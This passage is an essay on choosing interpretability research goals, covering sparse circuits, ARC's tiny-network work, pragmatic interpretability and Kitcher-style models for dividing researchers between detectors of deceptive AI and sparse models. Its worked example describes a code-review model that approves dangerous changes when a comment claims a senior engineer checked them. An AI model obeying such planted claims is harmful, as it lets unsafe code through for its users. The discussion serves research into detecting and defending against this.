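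A team member writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to build special models is a downside, which the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. OpenAI suggests reducing this downside by extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or by finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is more confident. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that the company can build the tools to make even the most advanced models understandable, because researchers can record everything inside a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a living brain. Goodfire also guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full time, so the field may have failed so far partly because it is small. The company has a commercial interest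 in this conclusion but admits that success is not guaranteed.

People can still misunderstand a network that was built to be understood. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published in February 2026, reports replicating the main results of Gao and colleagues, but it also presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models really compute. According to the outline of its audio version on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the procedure for finding circuits achieved a low error even on a nonsense task, and some parts played different roles in the circuit and in the whole model. The procedure may therefore be partly creating circuits and not just finding them, so a small, readable circuit is not enough to show that anyone has understood a network. This doesn't refute the approach, since the team's prediction about long lists came true in the whole model.

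### Starting with very small networks

Another way to keep the aim exact is to start with networks so small that people might fully understand them. One commenter on Gao's post wants a new laboratory to do this with language models, starting with one layer and moving to two and then four only after fully understanding the smaller ones. ARC also thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

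Complete understanding of the 432-weight network in AlgZoo is clearly different from the pragmatic aim, because the network has no practical use. It may also be attainable, and ARC's accuracy test offers a way to check, if applied carefully. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* reports calculating the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure found by running examples. But a random sample would need well over a hundred billion examples to give the true accuracy to six decimal places, so both figures probably came from the same examples. If so, the calculation describes mistakes the network had already made, whereas ARC wants an estimate made without seeing them.

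Success on tiny networks would not show that the same methods work on large ones. Some people hope to leave out unnecessary detail as they move to larger networks. Christiano doesn't expect ARC ever to do that, and plans to handle larger models by using more computation. This is possible only if the computation needed to explain a network grows no faster than the computation needed to train it, and he says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't meet this condition.

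ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability, since people may be unable to read the explanations it produces. It keeps the aim of complete explanations by dropping the requirement that people understand them. Gao's team still wants people to understand the explanations, and for now it gets closest with models that nobody would otherwise choose to use.

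## Choosing research goals in interpretability

Gao's team and Nanda's team each gave something up when complete understanding of large models looked out of reach. Nanda's gave up completeness, and Gao's, for now, mostly gave up ordinary models. A researcher who finds both arguments partly convincing still has to choose a project. She could do it in six steps:

1. Name the ideal, and decide whether it is a target, a direction or a standard.
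2. Find the strongest version of it that nobody has shown to be impossible.
3. Sketch the payoff curve. What would a third of the ideal be worth, or nine-tenths?
4. Choose an intermediate goal that would be worth reaching even if nobody ever got any further.
5. Decide how to measure progress, and which simpler method the project has to beat.
6. Set a time limit, and write down what result would end the project.

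Starting at step 5 is tempting because a measurable task is easier to find than a good reason for doing it. The last step has to come before the work begins, because people who have spent a year on a project easily find reasons to continue.

### One project from start to finish

Suppose a company uses a language model to review changes to its software. The model usually spots dangerous changes, but it often approves them if a comment in the code claims that a senior engineer has already checked them. Four researchers want to know why the comment has this effect.

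Their ideal is a complete account of what can lead the model to approve a dangerous change. They work toward it but don't promise to achieve it.

The strongest form of this account would let researchers say with certainty how the model will respond to any change anyone could write. Nobody could have such an account for every possible model, because some could contain a scrambled trigger, and it is doubtful that anyone could have one even for this model. A weaker version would give predictions that are very probably right, based on an explanation that may be too long for anyone to remember. Nobody has shown that this weaker version is impossible.

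The payoff curve depends on who writes the comments. If they come from honest but overconfident employees, a few common phrases probably cause most of the mistakes, and explaining those phrases brings most of the benefit. If they come from an attacker who can keep trying, blocking nine ways of fooling the model may achieve little, because the attacker will look for a tenth. The researchers decide to deal only with honest mistakes, and they tell the company this so that nobody relies on their work to stop attacks.

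Their intermediate goal is to find the activity inside the model that represents "somebody has checked this" and remove it, so that the model's assessment depends only on the code. Doing this would be useful even if they never explained anything else.

They try simpler remedies first. Deleting all the comments makes the model miss other flaws, because comments also explain what the code is for. Telling the model to ignore claims of approval works better. It reduces the share of dangerous changes the model approves from 30% to 20%, so a more complex method would need to get below 20%. The researchers also count how often the model rejects harmless changes, since a model that rejected everything would never approve a dangerous one.

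A colleague writes 1,000 new dangerous changes for the final test and keeps them secret until then. With only 200 changes, a drop from 20% to 15% could easily be luck. The researchers also have to predict which new comments will fool the model. If they can do this, they have probably found the cause rather than just a setting that happens to help.

They allow two weeks for exploring and two months for building a method. They will stop if they can't find the relevant activity, or if removing it doesn't bring the figure down to 15% without causing more rejections of harmless changes. They would still pursue the ideal if they gave up this intermediate goal. If they succeed, they will have to choose again, because the next most common cause of bad approvals may matter much less than a problem in some other model.

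### How long to explore

Nanda's team gives a line of exploration two weeks and drops it if it shows no promise by then. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers who want to continue without a task to test their ideas should set a second time limit and not extend it. The team also advises them to stop every few days to ask what they have found, and to talk to somebody outside the project when the time is up.

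Exploration can lead to a good test that nobody had planned. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the original model it was made from. The two mostly predicted the same next words, but they differed at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model could continue the correction fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but couldn't tell when to. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

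Other good projects start more slowly. Christina Lu, working with Jack Lindsey, began by asking what a model's "Assistant" character is. Her team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before it found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent this character. The team could ask testable questions only after that, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to trick. A strict two-week limit, even extended once, might have ended this project too early.

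The best time limit depends on how much the slow successes are worth. Suppose one exploration in ten succeeds after two weeks, another one in ten succeeds after eight, and the rest never do. In 40 weeks, a researcher with a two-week limit can try 20 ideas and expect two successes. With an eight-week limit, she can try about five and expect about one. But if a slow success is worth four times as much as a quick one, the longer limit is better, because its expected value equals about 2.7 quick successes rather than 2. If everyone in a field stops after two weeks, the field will never find the slow successes.

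### Matching an approach to a purpose

Barez and colleagues give broader advice, dividing interpretability into six approaches and matching each to a purpose. Besides the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, these include developmental interpretability, which studies how mechanisms form during training, and interpretability across time, which tries to predict and influence what a model will learn. The other two are introspective interpretability, in which researchers ask models to explain themselves, and automated interpretability, in which software, including AI agents, does much of the analysis.

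| Approach | Choose it in order to | Time to results | Robustness if the model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer now | Short | Medium |
| Ambitious | Guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour | Long | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities develop | Long | Unknown |
| Across time | Train and release safer products | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Give ordinary users explanations | Medium | Low |
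| Automated | Analyse more than people could by hand | Short | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are still useful to somebody who already has a goal. The researchers studying the code reviewer, for example, could ask the model why it approved a change and treat its answer as a guess to test. Barez and colleagues think self-reports are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

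The scheme is less useful for deciding whether a goal is worth pursuing, because it leaves out the chance of success. According to the table, anyone who wants a guarantee should choose the ambitious approach. This is good advice if the approach can provide one, but if it almost certainly can't, they should aim for something other than a guarantee.

In January 2026 Neel Somani proposed a goal between the pragmatic and ambitious ones. He wants researchers to be able to debug a model, which means finding the mechanism responsible for a fault, changing it, and proving that the change has done no other damage on a specified set of inputs. He compares this to work on a web browser, where programmers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

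Researchers might try to prove that no comment of up to ten words, using only words from a list of 1,000, can change the code reviewer's verdict on a given program. There are about 10³⁰ such comments, too many to test. A proof would cover all of them, though not longer comments, and would be worth having even if nobody ever proved anything else about the model.

The goal is therefore well defined, and reaching part of it is useful, but only if the specified inputs resemble those the model will receive. Somani accepts that attention, one of the main components of language models, is hard for current proof software to handle, and he suggests redesigning attention. He also thinks any plan that requires proving a model safe on all inputs is doomed. He may well be right about the largest models, but that isn't an objection to ARC's plan, which is to estimate how often a model will do something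 rare.

### Is there a way to attack the problem?

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) explained that he counted a problem as important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there.

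By this test, the value of completely understanding the largest models is not a reason to work on it, because nobody has a method that looks likely to succeed. Completely understanding the 432-weight network in AlgZoo passes the test, because people have already explained some of its neurons and can try to explain the others.

However, a problem that is out of reach today may become tractable next year. Hamming thought most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. An aim that looks unattainable can stay on such a list for years with almost no effort. But someone has to come up with the new idea, and if everybody waits for it, it may not come. Hamming's answer was to work on smaller, related problems. He believed Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, did less afterwards because he was no longer willing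 to start with small problems, which Hamming called "little acorns".

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley are more suspicious of ambitious goals. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argue that measuring your distance from such a goal can mislead you. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you first have to push them further in, which looks like moving away from the goal.

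They tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. A program produced many slightly different robots, kept some, varied those and repeated the process. When it kept the robots that finished closest to the exit, they tended to get stuck in dead ends nearby. When it kept robots that behaved differently from earlier ones, they reached the exit sooner. Robots selected for novelty nearly always succeeded in harder mazes, where those selected for closeness almost always failed. Selecting for novelty also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked further.

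*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) applies this to human achievement. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest aims, such as making a factory 5% more efficient. They object to using objectives for ambitious aims, because the early steps often look nothing like the result. For example, early computers needed vacuum tubes, but Stanley and Lehman point out that someone who thought only about computers would never have thought of vacuum tubes.

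Interpretability has had both of the problems they describe. Nanda's team was making autoencoders more accurate without getting closer to its goal, like a robot stuck in a dead end near the exit of a maze. And a measure that gives every method a score of zero can't show researchers which method is more promising.

This is a good argument against trusting a single score, but a weaker one for giving up the aim. A robot in a maze can reach only so many places, so if it keeps trying new ones it will probably find the exit. Interpretability researchers, however, could go on finding new features for ever. The experimenters also knew where the exit was, so they could tell when a robot had reached it. And although engines were not invented for aeroplanes, the Wright brothers went looking for a light one because they wanted to fly. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive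 labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that deliberately looking for new approaches is not always the best way for scientists to search, and Lehman and Stanley themselves say that it is no panacea.

Their argument does support choosing an intermediate goal for its own value rather than because it seems close to the ideal. If the goal doesn't lead to the ideal, the researchers will still have something useful.

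### Ideas worth pursuing before anyone has proved them

Researchers can work toward complete understanding without believing it is possible. Even Laudan, who objected to utopian aims, insisted that accepting an idea and pursuing it need different standards. He suggested that scientists should decide whether to pursue a theory by how fast it has recently been solving problems.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object to Laudan's test on the grounds that a project may be slow only because few people are working on it. Physicists made rapid progress with general relativity for about ten years after 1915. The field then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when more people took it up again and it flourished. Laudan's test would have counted against working on it just when it needed attention. The test also depends on recent trends continuing, and often they don't.

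Few interpretability researchers work on complete explanations. Slow progress alone doesn't show that a project is neglected, because hopeless projects are slow too. Comparing progress per person helps. If two people working on tiny networks produce one good result a year, and forty people working on detectors produce ten, the smaller group produces twice as many per person.

Duerr and Fischer propose comparing a project's likely intellectual benefits with the time and effort it would take. The benefits include explaining more, connecting separate findings and fitting with what people already know. They also include by-products, such as better techniques, that would be useful even if the main idea failed. Competent people can weigh these differently and still be rational, as long as they weigh them consistently from case to case.

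This explains how Gao and Nanda can look at the same evidence and reasonably choose different projects. It doesn't help much in deciding between those projects, but perhaps nobody needs to, because a field can do both.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher noticed that what is sensible for one scientist may be bad for science if everybody does it. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology, even if the evidence at the time was against them (*The Division of Cognitive Labor*, 1990).

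His model shows why. Suppose ten researchers want a reliable way to catch AI models that deceive people. They can build detectors for ordinary models, or they can try to make sparse models good enough to replace them. If n researchers work on detectors and the rest on sparse models, the chances of success are

detectors: 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ)

sparse models: 0.3(1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

These numbers are invented. However many people work on detectors, the chance that detectors will work stays below a limit of 60%. For sparse models, the limit is 30%. Each extra person closes 30% of the remaining gap to the limit. Like Kitcher, we can assume for simplicity that at most one of the approaches will work, so we can add the two chances.

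| On detectors | On sparse models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 71.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 74.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 75.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 74.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 72.1% |

Sparse models are only half as promising, but four of the ten researchers should work on them. Kitcher gives a formula for the best number:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two limits, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Here k is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and n comes to 5.97.

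A researcher working alone would have an 18% chance with detectors and a 9% chance with sparse models. If all ten researchers choose by comparing these chances, they will all build detectors. But the tenth person to work on detectors adds only 0.7 percentage points, while the first to work on sparse models adds 9 points. A researcher should therefore find out what everyone else is doing before she decides, and she may do the most good with an approach that she thinks is worse.

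The best split depends on the assumptions. It would be seven and three if both approaches could work and their chances were independent. The general advice holds up well even if the numbers are wrong. If the limit for sparse models is 10% rather than 30%, dividing the researchers six and four lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point compared with the best split. If the limit is 30%, putting everyone on detectors lowers it by 17 points.

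Dividing researchers between approaches can be a mistake if an approach achieves little without a large team. Kitcher also considers returns that start slowly, speed up and then level off. Suppose each approach needs all ten researchers to reach its limit, and a share x of them gives it 3x² − 2x³ of that limit. Dividing them six and four then gives a 49% chance of success, while putting all ten on detectors gives 60%. Returns may follow this pattern in projects that need expensive computers and many engineers. They are less likely to do so in work on tiny networks, where one person can make progress alone.

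### Faster research and shorter deadlines

AI agents that do research will change the best split, though not always in the obvious direction. The table shows what happens if agents let each person do three times as much work, or if a deadline leaves time for only a third as much.

| Change | Detectors | Sparse models | Chance of success | If everyone builds detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 75.7% | 58.3% |
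| Agents triple all work | 5 | 5 | 89.6% | 60.0% |
| Agents triple work on detectors only | 4 | 6 | 85.6% | 60.0% |
| Agents triple work on sparse models only | 7 | 3 | 83.8% | 58.3% |
| Deadline cuts all work to a third | 8 | 2 | 43.2% | 41.7% |

If agents speed up both approaches, the researchers should split almost equally between them, because each approach soon has nearly all the effort it can use. If agents help only with detectors, some researchers should move to the other approach, because four people with agents do the work of twelve on detectors and a fifth would add very little.

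This assumes that agents make people faster but don't change what is possible. If agents could find explanations that no human would ever find, they would raise the 30% limit for sparse models, and more people should work on the approach.

Running many copies of one agent may also help less than expected, because they may all follow the same false lead. Barez and colleagues warn that an AI system that explains features can repeat the same mistake in every explanation, whereas human researchers tend to make different ones. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of the results, perhaps 5%, which takes some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

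A short deadline favours the more promising approach. If the deadline cut each person's output to less than about a fifth, all ten researchers should build detectors. A deadline can also affect one approach more than the other. If work on sparse models took so long that their limit before the deadline fell from 30% to 3%, only one researcher should work on them.

Nanda's team gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities within two to five years, because it thinks those cases are the most important to influence. But nobody knows the deadline. If the deadline is equally likely to cut everyone's work to a third or not to cut it at all, dividing the researchers six and four is about as good as seven and three. If agents triple everyone's speed but leave only a third of the time, researchers get the same amount done.

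### Getting people to spread out

Nobody assigns researchers to projects across a whole field. Barez and colleagues leave open how to divide resources between the six approaches, and call this a non-technical question.

Kitcher suggests that ambition might help divide researchers among different approaches. Suppose there is a prize for success, and everyone in the winning group has an equal chance of getting it. If all ten researchers build detectors, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize. Somebody who switches to sparse models has a 9% chance, so a selfish researcher will switch. A second will follow, but a third would have a lower chance of the prize after switching. The group ends up with eight people on detectors and two on sparse models, and a 71.8% chance of success. That is much better than if ten unselfish researchers all chose the approach they thought most likely to work, though it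 is not the best possible result.

This works only if the less popular approach has a fair chance at the prize. If journals and employers mainly reward quick demonstrations on the newest models, selfish researchers will crowd into that work too. It also fails when an approach needs a large team, because one person who switches to it alone achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move several people at once, as happened when Nanda's team changed its aim.

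*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* adds that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science, and that it is hard in practice to move scientists from one method to another. Training and recruitment therefore matter more than in Kitcher's model, where people switch methods without difficulty. Somebody who has spent years tracing circuits by hand can't quickly become an expert in mathematical proof. A student who starts a doctorate on tiny networks today may need four years to finish it, which is most of the period that Nanda's team prioritizes.
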